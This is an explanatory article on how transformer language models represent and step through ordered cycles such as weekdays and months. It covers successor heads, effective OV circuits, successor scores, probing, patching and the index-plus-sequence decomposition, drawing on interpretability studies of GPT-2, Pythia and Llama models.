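# How transformers represent and step through ordered cycles such as the days of the week: successor heads, position features and circular features

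## Ordered cycles and the parts of a transformer that handle them

An ordered cycle is a sequence whose last item leads back to its first, such as the days of the week, the months of the year or the hours of the day. Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. They handle ordered cycles although nobody built a calendar into them. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) give the example of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model that continues "If this is January, the next is" with "February". The mechanism that produces this answer formed during training. Since 2023 several research groups have searched for it inside the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

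The days of the week form both a list and a cycle. In a list that begins with Monday, Sunday comes last, but Monday also follows Sunday just as Tuesday follows Monday. If a model placed the days along a line from one to seven, it would preserve the order of the list, but the step from Sunday to Monday would go back six places while every other step went forward one. If it spaced them evenly around a circle, all seven steps would be alike, but nothing in the circle would mark where the week starts. Ordinary text involves both the list and the cycle, so a model that predicts text well has to account for both somehow.

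"Weekday" here means any of the seven days, including Saturday and Sunday, as it does in *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026).

### Lines, cycles and lists that end

Gould and colleagues assembled eight sequences to test whether models can step from one item to the next: the numerals from 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the letters, the days, the months, the day prefixes such as "Mon", and the month prefixes such as "Jan". Only the days and months wrap around. The researchers count "January" as the successor of "December", but they give "Z" no successor.

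Among the sequences that do not wrap, the alphabet ends at Z, while numbers and years continue indefinitely. The numerals in the test stop at 200 only because the researchers chose that limit. A cycle also limits how far apart two items can be. Two months are at most six steps apart, counting in the shorter direction, while two years can be any number of steps apart.

A model's representation of a concept can have a different shape from the concept itself. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the years of the twentieth century arranged in a loop inside GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI, although 1999 does not lead back to 1900.

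Counting past the end of a cycle requires modular addition, which starts again from the beginning after a fixed number, as on a clock. For example, August is month 8, so six months later is 8 + 6 = 14. There are only 12 months, so we subtract 12 to get 2, which is February. A week has 7 days, so if Monday is day 1, three days after Friday is 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1, which is Monday. In general, the answer is $a + b \pmod m$, where $a$ is the starting item, $b$ is the count and $m$ is the length of the cycle. Finding the month two months after March needs no subtraction, so a correct answer of "May" is not evidence that a model can count past the end of the cycle.

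A correct "February" also doesn't show how the model got there. The model might have computed 14 and translated it into a month, gone halfway round a circle of months without representing 14 anywhere, or stored the answer. It probably did not run a general routine for modular arithmetic. Engels and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)" and found their accuracy trivial, although both could do a good share of the equivalent sums with weekdays. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, report the same inability in the later Llama-3.1-8B for the moduli 7, 12 and 24.

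### Three tasks that are easy to run together

The simplest task is naming the next item, such as Tuesday after Monday. Models with only about a billion active parameters (values learned in training) get it right most of the time. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports tests of three such models on five-item runs of days, months, ordinals and numbers. The correct next item was the model's first choice in 76 to 81 percent of cases.

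Counting forward by $k$ items is harder. Engels and colleagues used prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". They combined every weekday with every count from one to seven, which gave 49 sums, and made 144 sums for months in the same way. Mistral 7B solved 31 of the weekday sums and 125 of the month sums. Llama 3 8B solved 29 weekday sums and 143 month sums.

*Encoding where an item stands* is a property of the model's internal state, not a behaviour. The state at "February" encodes the month's place in the sequence, called its index, if it contains the information that February is second. A model's outputs can give indirect evidence of an index. According to *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), one component of GPT-2 that mostly outputs the next number sometimes turned "February" into "third". A stored pair "February, March" could not produce that word, so the component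 must have used some information about February's rank.

Having one of these abilities does not guarantee having another. A model could name the next day from seven stored pairs, each day paired with the next, without encoding an index for any day. Someone who can only name the next day can count forward five days by repeating that step five times, without using addition. A model may also encode the index of every month but be unable to count.

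Index is also different from a token's position in the prompt. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, a word or part of one.) In "The meeting moved from Friday to Wednesday", Wednesday is the seventh word in the sentence and the third day of the week. GPT-2 has a separate set of learned vectors for positions in the prompt. Engels and colleagues point to earlier work that found these vectors arranged in a helix, which looks like a circle from one end but is unrelated to weekdays or months.

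### One token's path through a transformer

Take the prompt "Two days from Monday is". The model first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, and gets a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). This vector is the start of the token's residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every later layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

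$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. Layers add to the stream and do not replace it, so information written early can persist until a much later layer reads it.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. Each layer has a number of attention heads working side by side, and each head does two separable things. Its QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head looks: at the position of "is" it assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights sum to one. Its OV circuit (output and value) determines what the head writes once it looks somewhere. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head adds

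$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

to the stream at position $i$, with $a_{i,j}$ the weight on position $j$ and $x_j$ the stream there. Because the two circuits come apart, one can ask what a head would write if it looked only at "Monday", without finding a sentence in which it does so. The research on successor heads, whose output favours the next item of a sequence, depends on this.

The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, comes after attention. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function to get the activations of its neurons, and multiplies those by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it cannot combine "two" with "Monday" until attention heads have brought information about both to the same position.

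At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If the model is correct, "Wednesday" has the highest. Because every component adds its output to the stream, each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, as Ferrando and colleagues show, and researchers can calculate how much a single head contributed to "Wednesday". Layer normalisation, a rescaling step between layers, complicates this calculation, so researchers usually treat it as a fixed factor for a given input.

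### Tools for reading and changing activations

The vectors along this path are the model's activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this token is a Monday", that the model encodes in a direction of its activations or in a subspace of a few dimensions. Barez and colleagues also require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept in question, while Engels and colleagues define features purely statistically. Under the statistical definition, finding a circle of weekdays in the activations is enough to call it a feature, even if the model doesn't use it.

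A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. They collect activations at weekday tokens in many sentences, label each with its day, and look for a weighted sum of the activation values that predicts the label. If the probe succeeds on sentences it has not seen, the day can be read from the activations.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting activations along two of these directions gives a flat picture of data with thousands of dimensions. The direction of greatest variation may not be the one a researcher is looking for. When Gupta and colleagues applied PCA to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the weekday in sentences like "It was {time} on {day}.", the first component mostly tracked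 the clock time, and the days separated along the second and third.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Training minimises

$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \alpha \|h\|_1,$$

where $z$ is the activation, $\hat z$ the reconstruction and $h$ the list of amounts in which the dictionary entries appear. The second term penalises the use of many entries at once. An activation at "Monday" might come apart into an entry for Mondays, one for dates in general and one for the start of a sentence. But nobody tells the SAE what to look for, and researchers have to work out afterwards what each entry responds to.

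The remaining tools intervene on the model. Ablation replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If the model then no longer predicts "Tuesday" after "Monday", the component mattered for that prediction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, think using the average is slightly better justified, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. They also warn that other components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, which can make an important head look less important than it is.

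Patching is more selective. One runs the model on "Two days from Friday is", saves the activation at "Friday", and then runs the model on "Two days from Monday is" with the saved activation in place of the one at "Monday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, that activation carries the starting day. Copying from a correct run into a corrupted one tests whether the patched piece is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as one would expect when the model counts forward. For example, if the correct prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the corrupted prompt is "Four days from Friday is", restoring only the activation at "Monday" should give Friday, not Wednesday, because the answer also depends on the count. A researcher who looked only for "Wednesday" would wrongly conclude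 that the activation at "Monday" did not matter.

In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to an activation, $x' = x + \alpha v$, and observe the output. For weekdays, $v$ could be the average activation at "Tuesday" minus the average at "Monday", and $\alpha$ scales the vector. Unlike patching, which inserts values the model produced on a real prompt, steering may create an activation that no real sentence produces. The model's behavior may then be weak evidence of how it normally works.

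### Readable information and used information

A probe can read the weekday off an activation with perfect accuracy even if no later layer uses the weekday. Ferrando and colleagues note that probing shows a correlation between activations and labels, which the model may not use. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) described a way to test whether a model uses a property, such as a word's part of speech, by erasing it from the activations of the language model BERT and measuring how much the model's word predictions change. High probe accuracy was a poor guide to whether erasing a property changed the predictions.

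Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents both days and months in circular arrangements, but on their counting tasks it solved 8 of the 49 weekday sums and 10 of the 144 month sums. Answering "Monday" every time would get 7 of the 49 right, and answering "January" every time would get 12 of the 144. GPT-2 may use the circles for some other prediction, but it cannot count with them, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can do the sums.

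*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept was generally not the best one for changing what the model does, though the difference was one of degree. The study covered 50 concepts in four open models and measured how strongly the output responds to a small movement along various directions. The directions that linear probes found had 37.6 percent more influence than random ones. Subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average with it gave directions with 26.4 percent more influence than the probes' directions. Confining the probes to directions to which the output is sensitive improved steering by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, and reduced detection by 3 percent. The concepts were things like expressions of trust, so weekdays could behave differently.

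*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a failed probe is weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot detect. An activation can also matter for one task but not another, or at one position in the prompt but not the next. Feucht and colleagues could find a circle of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the token that names the starting day, but not at the final token in the layer where the model combines that day with the count.

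## Successor heads: attention heads that output the next item

Research on successor heads began with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In a LessWrong post, Gould, Ho and colleagues explained how the model completes prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Two members of that group then worked with two other colleagues to look for the same behaviour in other models. Their paper, *Successor Heads*, came out in December 2023 and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024.

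### Next-day prediction in GPT-2 small

The LessWrong study used seven prompts, one for each day of the week, and GPT-2 small completed all of them correctly. To see what each head contributed, the researchers applied the logit lens, which multiplies a component's output directly by the unembedding matrix. Of the model's 144 heads, only head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1, counting both from zero) ranked the correct next day above the other six on every prompt. Its top tokens also included irrelevant words, and sometimes "Tuesday" without its usual leading space, which GPT-2 treats as a different token.

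Head 10.3, one layer later, copied the day already in the prompt. Its output, read through the logit lens, gave that day an average probability of 0.59. Copying the day doesn't answer the question, but the researchers suggest that it keeps the subject of the prompt available to later layers.

Head 9.1 put only 21 percent of its attention on the day and most of the rest on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Forcing it to attend only to the day improved the model's answers. The word "tomorrow" seems to control how much the head attends to the day. Adding five times the vector for "tomorrow" to the residual stream after layer 8 raised the share of attention on the day to 59 percent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 3 percent. So the context affected whether the head attended to "Monday", but once it did, it needed very little context to output "Tuesday".

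The researchers then cut the model down to see how few parts could do the task. They kept heads 9.1 and 10.3, forced both to attend to the day, and gave them only the output of the first layer's MLP as input. The reduced model got five of the seven prompts right. After Monday it predicted "Tuesday" without the space, and after Sunday the logit for Sunday was too high. Adding layer 9's MLP, which mainly lowers the logit of the day already in the prompt, fixed both errors, so two heads and two MLPs were enough for all seven days.

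The same small circuit also worked for months it had not been designed for, except that after July it gave "Aug" instead of "August". Head 9.1 on its own ranked the correct month first for 11 of the 12 months in the full model, more than any other head. GPT-2 small did poorly on the number prompts, even though a reduced setup with head 9.1 attending to the number gave the correct successor for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100.

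### The effective OV circuit

A head's OV circuit is separate from its QK circuit, so Gould and colleagues could search for successor heads using only a model's weights. They computed a table that they call the effective OV circuit.

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one token $t$, such as "Monday". The sum over positions in the attention formula then has only one term, and the head writes $W_{OV}\,x_t$, where $x_t$ is the residual stream at that token. (Vectors are columns here, so each matrix stands to the left of what it multiplies.) Multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns this into logits:

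$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,x_t.$$

In a running model, $x_t$ depends on the rest of the sentence and on every earlier layer. Gould and colleagues replaced it with a vector that depends only on the token, namely the output of the first layer's MLP when its input is the token's embedding. Doing this for the whole vocabulary at once gives

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

The calculation runs from right to left. $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, with one column for each token. $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first layer's MLP, which processes each column separately. $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. The value matrix compresses the vector into a smaller space (64 dimensions in GPT-2 small, against 768 in the residual stream), and the output matrix expands it again. $W_U$ then converts the result into one logit for each token. The final table has a column for every token the head might attend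 to and a row for every token it might promote. The entry in column "Monday" and row "Tuesday" is the amount by which the head would raise the logit of "Tuesday" after attending to "Monday".

$\mathrm{MLP}_0$, the first layer's MLP, matters even though the embedding already identifies the token, because heads in the middle of a model never receive bare embeddings. In the LessWrong study, removing $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ harmed next-day prediction more than removing any other MLP. In *Circuits Updates*, an informal set of notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Ameisen and Batson (2024) also noticed that the vectors for ordered tokens change sharply between the embedding and the output of $\mathrm{MLP}_0$.

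Since the calculation includes the MLP, the MLP could already have turned "Monday" into "Tuesday", with the head only passing it on. Gould and colleagues checked this by applying the Tuned Lens to the output of $\mathrm{MLP}_0$, without the head. The Tuned Lens is a version of the logit lens with a trained translation step that makes early layers easier to read. It produced the successor for fewer than 1 percent of the tokens, so the head's own matrix does the incrementing in this calculation. The test doesn't remove the head from a running model, so it doesn't measure how much the model's answers depend on the head.

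The effective OV circuit also leaves out the QK circuit, everything the layers between the first MLP and the head add to the residual stream, and everything after the head. A head that never attends to a weekday in real text could still have a perfect effective OV circuit for weekdays.

### The successor score

The successor score reduces this large table to one number. Let $T$ be the set of test tokens, $F(t)$ the sequence to which token $t$ belongs, $s(t)$ its successor and $M_h$ the effective OV circuit of head $h$. The score is

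$$\frac{1}{|T|}\,\bigl|\{\,t\in T : s(t)=\arg\max_{u\in F(t)} M_h[u,t]\,\}\bigr|.$$

A head's score is the share of tokens for which the successor has the highest logit among the items in the same sequence. Gould and colleagues pooled the tokens of their eight sequences, from numerals to month prefixes, and set the threshold for a successor head at one half.

The logits below are invented. Each row shows the logits a head would output for the seven days when it attends to the day on the left, with the highest in bold.

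| Attends to | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 | **4.1** | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | pass |
| Tuesday | −1.2 | 0.6 | **4.3** | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | pass |
| Wednesday | −1.5 | −1.0 | 0.4 | **4.0** | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 | pass |
| Thursday | −1.4 | −1.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 | **4.4** | 2.4 | 1.5 | pass |
| Friday | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.5 | **4.2** | 2.3 | pass |
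| Saturday | 0.2 | −1.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | **3.9** | pass |
| Sunday | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.8 | 0.3 | **2.1** | fail |

Six of the seven days pass, so the score for weekdays is 6/7, or about 0.86. The head fails on Sunday because it gives Sunday a logit of 2.1 and Monday only 1.7. The score depends only on how the logits rank, so raising Monday's logit by 0.5 would bring the score to 1, but lowering it by 10 would leave the score unchanged.

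For the same reason, the score does not depend on the size of a head's output. Dividing every number in the table by 1,000 would leave the score at 6/7, but the head would then have almost no effect on the model's output.

The score also doesn't compare the successor with tokens outside the sequence. Given "Monday", a head could rank "Tuesday" first among the days while giving "2" or "Feb" a higher logit than any day. Ameisen and Batson used a stricter count, which required the successor to rank first among the tokens from all their ordered sequences combined.

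### Which models have them

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They studied head L12H0 (layer 12, head 0) in Pythia-1.4B most closely. Its successor score was about eight times that of the next-best head in the model. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the next-best head scored at most about 0.13.

GPT-2 Large is an exception, with no head that meets the definition, although GPT-2 small has one. The larger model can presumably continue a list of days if the smaller one can, so succession may not need a single head that meets the definition. Several heads could produce the next item together, or MLPs could do it.

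Ameisen and Batson repeated the search in an 18-layer model, with numbers in three notations, letters, days and months. The best head mapped about 80 percent of the ordered tokens to their successors, even under the stricter count. The second-best head reached about 60 percent, so succession was less concentrated in one head than in Pythia-1.4B. When the second head was wrong, it usually still produced a token of the same broad type, mapping numbers to other numbers and dates to other dates.

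### How they form and change in training

Successor heads emerge during training, and they don't necessarily keep their role. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) examined checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Successor heads appeared early in training, at similar token counts across model sizes, around the time the models learned to complete a span of years. Induction heads, which repeat patterns from earlier in the prompt, had appeared shortly before, in most models soon after 2 billion tokens.

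Later in training, total successor behaviour declined in the parts of the network that handled the years task, but performance on the task did not. In Pythia-160M, the main successor head (layer 5, head 9) lost its successor behaviour towards the end of training, just as head 0 in layer 11 began to show more of it. Tigges and colleagues think it plausible that other components make up for such losses, a process called self-repair, but they did not establish how.

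A successor head's index therefore applies to a specific checkpoint. A researcher who examined Pythia-160M before the switch would identify a different successor head than a researcher who examined it afterwards, even though both checkpoints have the same model name.

### Successor heads at work in a running model

The successor score comes from weights alone, so ablation is needed to show whether a high-scoring head matters when the model reads an actual sequence. Gould and colleagues tested L12H0 on 64 prompts containing numbered lists, and in all 64 it was the most important head for predicting the next number.

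Ameisen and Batson ran their model on whole sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and ablated each head by replacing its output with its average. The three heads with the highest weight-based scores, in layers 10, 11 and 13, ranked first, third and fifth by the damage ablation caused, which is good agreement for a score computed without any sequences. The heads ranked second and fourth were in layers 3 and 5, and their weights showed little sign of succession. Ameisen and Batson suggest that these heads may affect where the later successor heads attend, or may influence MLPs in later layers. Attribution patching, a faster approximation to ablation, agreed with the other methods on the top head but on little else.

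*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, by Lan, Torr and Barez, looked for the whole circuit around head 9.1 in GPT-2 small. Its prompts mixed sequence items with ordinary words. One began "Kyle was born in February", gave March for Bob and April for Grant, and ended just before Madison's month. Other versions used numerals and number words instead of months. The researchers removed components one at a time, discarding those whose removal left at least 80 percent of the model's performance intact, until they could discard no more.

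The three remaining circuits shared several heads. Head 4.4 responds to neighbouring members of a sequence that are in the right order. When a prompt contained months in order and numerals out of order, the head linked the months to one another but did not link the numerals. Head 7.11 carries this information to the end of the prompt, and head 9.1 then attends to the most recent item. Removing head 9.1 reduced performance by 35 percent on numerals, 28 percent on number words and 43 percent on months. Removing head 4.4 reduced performance on months by 73 percent. A successor head only steps from one item to the next, so a model also needs other heads to find the sequence in a sentence.

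The study attributes most of that step to the MLP of layer 9, not to head 9.1. Under the logit lens, the correct item usually ranked first only after this MLP, and removing the MLP cut performance by more than 90 percent. The authors suggest that head 9.1 may only be boosting the answer or acting as a backup.

Both results also fit the LessWrong study's finding that the same MLP suppresses the item already in the prompt. Lan and his co-authors measured performance as the logit of the next item minus the logit of the last item shown. An MLP that lowers the logit of "April" widens the gap between "May" and "April" without computing what follows April. It can also make "May" the top prediction by lowering "April" below it. The reduced weekday circuit favours this reading, because without the MLP it already produced the right day for six of the seven prompts, counting "Tuesday" without its space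 as correct. The two studies used different prompts, though, and the MLP may well both suppress the current item and help compute the next one.

Llama-2-7B has a similar arrangement. Head 5.25 detects items that are in order, and head 20.17 attends to the latest item and promotes the next. Removing head 20.17 reduced performance by 57 percent on numerals, 40 percent on number words and 27 percent on months. The head's successor score was 33 percent, compared with an average of 0.46 percent across the model's 1,024 heads. The researchers used their own set of tokens to calculate this score, so it isn't directly comparable with those in *Successor Heads*.

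The study also removed all the heads it had found for one task and tested the model on others. Removing the heads found for the months task made Llama-2-7B fail on all 50 two-digit additions, while removing randomly chosen heads made it fail on about a third. This is evidence that months and arithmetic rely on some of the same components, but because so many heads were removed at once, it can't show that the successor head is one of them.

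### Induction heads and greater-than circuits

An induction head can also output "Tuesday" after "Monday", but it does so by copying from earlier text. Tigges and colleagues describe induction heads as working on text of the form A B … A. They attend to B, the token that followed the earlier A, and promote it again. If "Monday, Tuesday" appears earlier in the prompt, an induction head can complete a second "Monday" with "Tuesday" without any information about the order of the week.

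Induction heads and successor heads respond differently to the prompt "Monday Friday Monday". An induction head promotes "Friday", because "Friday" came after "Monday" earlier in the prompt. A successor head that attends to the last "Monday" promotes "Tuesday". The difference lies mainly in the OV circuit, which determines how an attended token affects the output. This circuit can be written as a table with a row for each input day and a column for each output day, both in weekday order. An induction head copies the token it attends to, so its largest entries are on the diagonal, where input and output match. A successor head's largest entries are one step off the diagonal, where the output is the day after the input.

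In a prompt that goes through the week twice, induction alone can predict nearly every day of the second pass. A test of succession therefore needs prompts in which the answer has not already appeared after the same item.

The greater-than task involves many model components and has many right answers. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", a model should assign more probability to the endings from 33 to 99 than to the rest. Researchers measure success by adding up the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracting those of the invalid ones. A successor head attending to "32" promotes "33", which is only one of the 67 valid endings, but Tigges and colleagues still count successor heads among the components that support this task in Pythia models. Many successor heads also generally promote later items over earlier ones, which would help too.

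The two groups of heads may overlap. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* selected five candidate heads for each task in Pythia 1B, based on which earlier token they attended to. Two heads were candidates for both tasks. Removing the five greater-than candidates lowered accuracy on that task by 69 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers had no effect.

### What a high score can conceal

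Gould and colleagues list 294 tokens across their eight sequences, and 200 of them are numerals. A head that incremented every numeral and nothing else would score about 0.68 on that list. This is above one half, so researchers would call it a successor head even though it failed on every day and month.

| Tokens | Number | Share of list |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 200 | 68% |
| Number words and ordinals | 30 | 10% |
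| Letters | 26 | 9% |
| Months and month prefixes | 24 | 8% |
| Days and day prefixes | 14 | 5% |

Including variant forms of the same items expands the list to 1,041 tokens, which probably reduces the problem with numerals. Numerals have fewer variants than words like "Monday" because they have no capitals. If each numeral appears twice, once with a space before it and once without, numerals make up 400 of the 1,041 tokens, or 38 percent. A head would then need to get some words right too, but it could still fail on every weekday because days are a small part of either list.

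The boundary counts for even less of the score. Only days and months wrap around, so only four tokens in the short list ("Sunday", "December", "Sun" and "Dec") test whether a head can return to the start. They make up 1.4 percent of the total. A head that was perfect everywhere except at the boundary would score 0.986, and no one could tell from that total that it treated the week as a list and not as a cycle. A head that handled only the days of the week, but handled them perfectly, Sunday included, would score about 0.05.

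Scoring each sequence separately avoids this. With only seven days, each failure lowers the weekday score by 14 percentage points, so a head that fails on Sunday is easy to spot. The evidence that head 9.1 handles weekdays comes from the LessWrong study's tests on days. Lan, Torr and Barez report a score of 87 for this head, but that score covers only the numerals from 1 to 97.

### Newer models

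Little published work from 2025 or 2026 measures successor scores in newer models. The closest study is *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, which compares Pythia 1B with two later open models of similar active size, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. It selected candidate heads by how strongly they attended to the most recent item, then removed the top five in each model.

In OLMoE, removing the five candidates lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while removing the heads that attend to the previous token lowered it by 58. In OLMo, removing the candidates lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average. In Pythia 1B, 91 percent of the top candidate's attention went to the token before the latest item and only 7 percent to the item itself.

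This shows that attention to the latest item is a poor way to find the heads on which succession depends. OLMo and OLMoE may still have successor heads, because a head that attends to "Monday" can write anything, and the study did not check what its candidates wrote. Finding out whether the definition in *Successor Heads* applies to these models would require computing their effective OV circuits.

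The name has also begun to spread to other kinds of heads. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), which examines how models count items in long texts, uses "successor-like" for heads that attend from one character to the separator just before it. The paper states that the label doesn't assume that these heads increment anything.

### One head, several roles

Gould and colleagues studied what a successor head does in ordinary text by running Pythia-1.4B on 128 passages from the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. They measured how much the head, L12H0, reduced the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the actual next token. They then sorted the cases where the head helped by what it was doing. Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the reduction in loss.

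In some of the remaining passages, the head helped complete an acronym from the words it stands for, such as "WHO" after "World Health Organization". In others it promoted a token that had already appeared, much as an ordinary copying head would. The successor score could not have revealed either role, because it covers only tokens from ordered sequences.

"Successor head" is a fair name for how L12H0 treats ordered tokens, but it isn't a full description of the head. The name suggests that the head's purpose is incrementing, which accounts for only 38 percent of its measured benefit. However, days, months and numbered items are rare in most text, so a head that only incremented would have no effect most of the time. That succession even so provides 38 percent of the benefit suggests that it is a major role and not a side effect.

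Ameisen and Batson's results suggest that being a successor head is a matter of degree. They applied independent component analysis to the tables of ordered tokens for every head in their model. This method looks for a small set of patterns that can be mixed to produce all the tables. One pattern was succession, with some spillover between related forms, so that "1" led to "2", "two" and "second". Another was copying, which mapped "Monday" to "Monday" and "Mon". Others promoted a whole category, such as all small English numbers. Each head was a weighted mixture of these patterns, and the heads with the highest scores had the largest weights on succession. A threshold of one half therefore divides a continuous range. The analysis covered only ordered tokens, so it would not show roles such as completing acronyms.

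## A shared position index and the mod-10 features

Head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B uses the same matrix to turn "2" into "3" and "February" into "March". Gould and colleagues proposed that the vectors for "2", "second" and "February" share a part that encodes the second position in a sequence, and that the head increments that part whatever sequence the token comes from. The matrix would then not need a separate rule for each pair, though in principle it could contain one.

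### Splitting "February" into "second" and "month"

Let $x_{i,s}$ be the vector for the token at index $i$ of sequence $s$, taken from the output of the first layer's MLP as for the successor score. The claim is that

$$x_{i,s} \approx v_i + v_s,$$

where $v_i$ depends only on the index and $v_s$ only on the sequence. "February" is then $v_2 + v_{\text{month}}$, and "second" is $v_2 + v_{\text{ordinal}}$. If this is right, the step from "February" to "March" should be roughly the same vector as the step from "second" to "third". The sequence part cancels in both cases and leaves $v_3 - v_2$.

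Such a split would explain how one matrix can increment so many sequences. A matrix acts on each part of a sum separately, so when the head attends to "February" its output is

$$W_U W_{OV}\,x_{2,\text{month}} \approx W_U W_{OV}\,v_2 + W_U W_{OV}\,v_{\text{month}}.$$

The first term could raise the logits of every token that comes third in its sequence, including "3", "third", "C" and "March". The second could raise the logits of all the months. Only "March" gains from both, so it would get the highest logit without the head needing a rule specific to months.

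The runners-up in a successor head's output look like what such a sum would produce. In the best head that Ameisen and Batson found, "1" led most strongly to "2". Other outputs that scored well were "two", "second" and "February", which have the right index but the wrong sequence, and "3" and "4", which have the right sequence but the wrong index. Ameisen and Batson also point out that two of the patterns from their component analysis match the two parts of the sum. The succession pattern advances the index but partly loses the sequence, and one of the category patterns keeps the sequence but loses the index.

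### Learning the two projections

The model only produces the sum of $v_2$ and $v_{\text{month}}$, so neither can be observed directly. To separate them, Gould and colleagues learned two linear maps, here called $P$ and $Q$. $P$ should extract the index part of any token's vector and $Q$ the sequence part. They required the maps to sum to the identity, $P + Q = I$, so that the two parts always add up to the original vector.

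Training relies on mixing tokens. Take the index part of "fifth" and the sequence part of "February", and add them:

$$P\,x_{\text{fifth}} + Q\,x_{\text{February}}.$$

If the split is right, the result should decode to "May", the fifth month. Because $Q = I - P$, the same mixture can be written as

$$x_{\text{February}} + P\,(x_{\text{fifth}} - x_{\text{February}}),$$

which says to start from "February" and add only the index component of the difference between the two tokens. If $P$ were the identity, the mixture would simply be "fifth", and if $P$ were zero it would still be "February". The losses therefore make a demand on each map. $P$ has to keep whatever distinguishes fifth place from second place and discard whatever distinguishes an ordinal from a month. $Q$ has to do the reverse. Mixing a token with itself is no test at all, since the constraint guarantees that the token comes back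 unchanged.

Requiring the labels from $P$ and $Q$ to add up to the model's own vector largely prevents the maps from producing labels that match nothing in the model. Pythia-1.4B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, while the eight sequences contain only 1,041 tokens, including variant forms. When there are fewer tokens than dimensions, an unconstrained linear map can generally send each token to any chosen vector. $P$ could then attach an arbitrary label for "second" to several unrelated tokens, and $Q$ an arbitrary label for "month", even if the model itself had no such parts.

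On pairs of tokens held out from training, the mixtures decoded to the right token with an accuracy of 1.00. This is strong evidence that the model's vectors have something close to the additive form, but the test is fairly easy because both tokens in a held-out pair may have appeared in other training pairs.

### Roman numerals, and the test after the head

In a stricter test, Gould and colleagues applied the split to Roman numerals, which neither map had been fitted to, and it transferred. For example, combining the index part of "VII" with the sequence part of "February" should give "July".

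The ambiguous cases were "I", "V" and "X", which, unlike "II" or "VII", are also letters. As Roman numerals they stand for 1, 5 and 10, but they are the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet, and "I" is also an English pronoun. In a sentence such as "Chapter V follows Chapter IV", the context would show which meaning applies, but here the first layer's MLP receives only the token's embedding. That embedding is the same for every use of "V", so it isn't clear which index the projection should recover.

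Unlike the first test, the second uses the successor head. It passes the mixture through the head's OV circuit and checks whether the output is the successor of the intended token, so a mixture that stands for "May" should produce "June". Accuracy fell to 0.90 on held-out pairs and to 0.125 on Roman numerals.

The drop to 0.90 is modest, but 0.125 means that only one Roman-numeral mixture in eight worked. The original claim was that index and sequence are separable in the model's vectors, and that the successor head increments this same index whatever the sequence. Decoding before the head supports the first part, even for Roman numerals. The second part is well supported for the sequences used in training, but has very little support beyond them.

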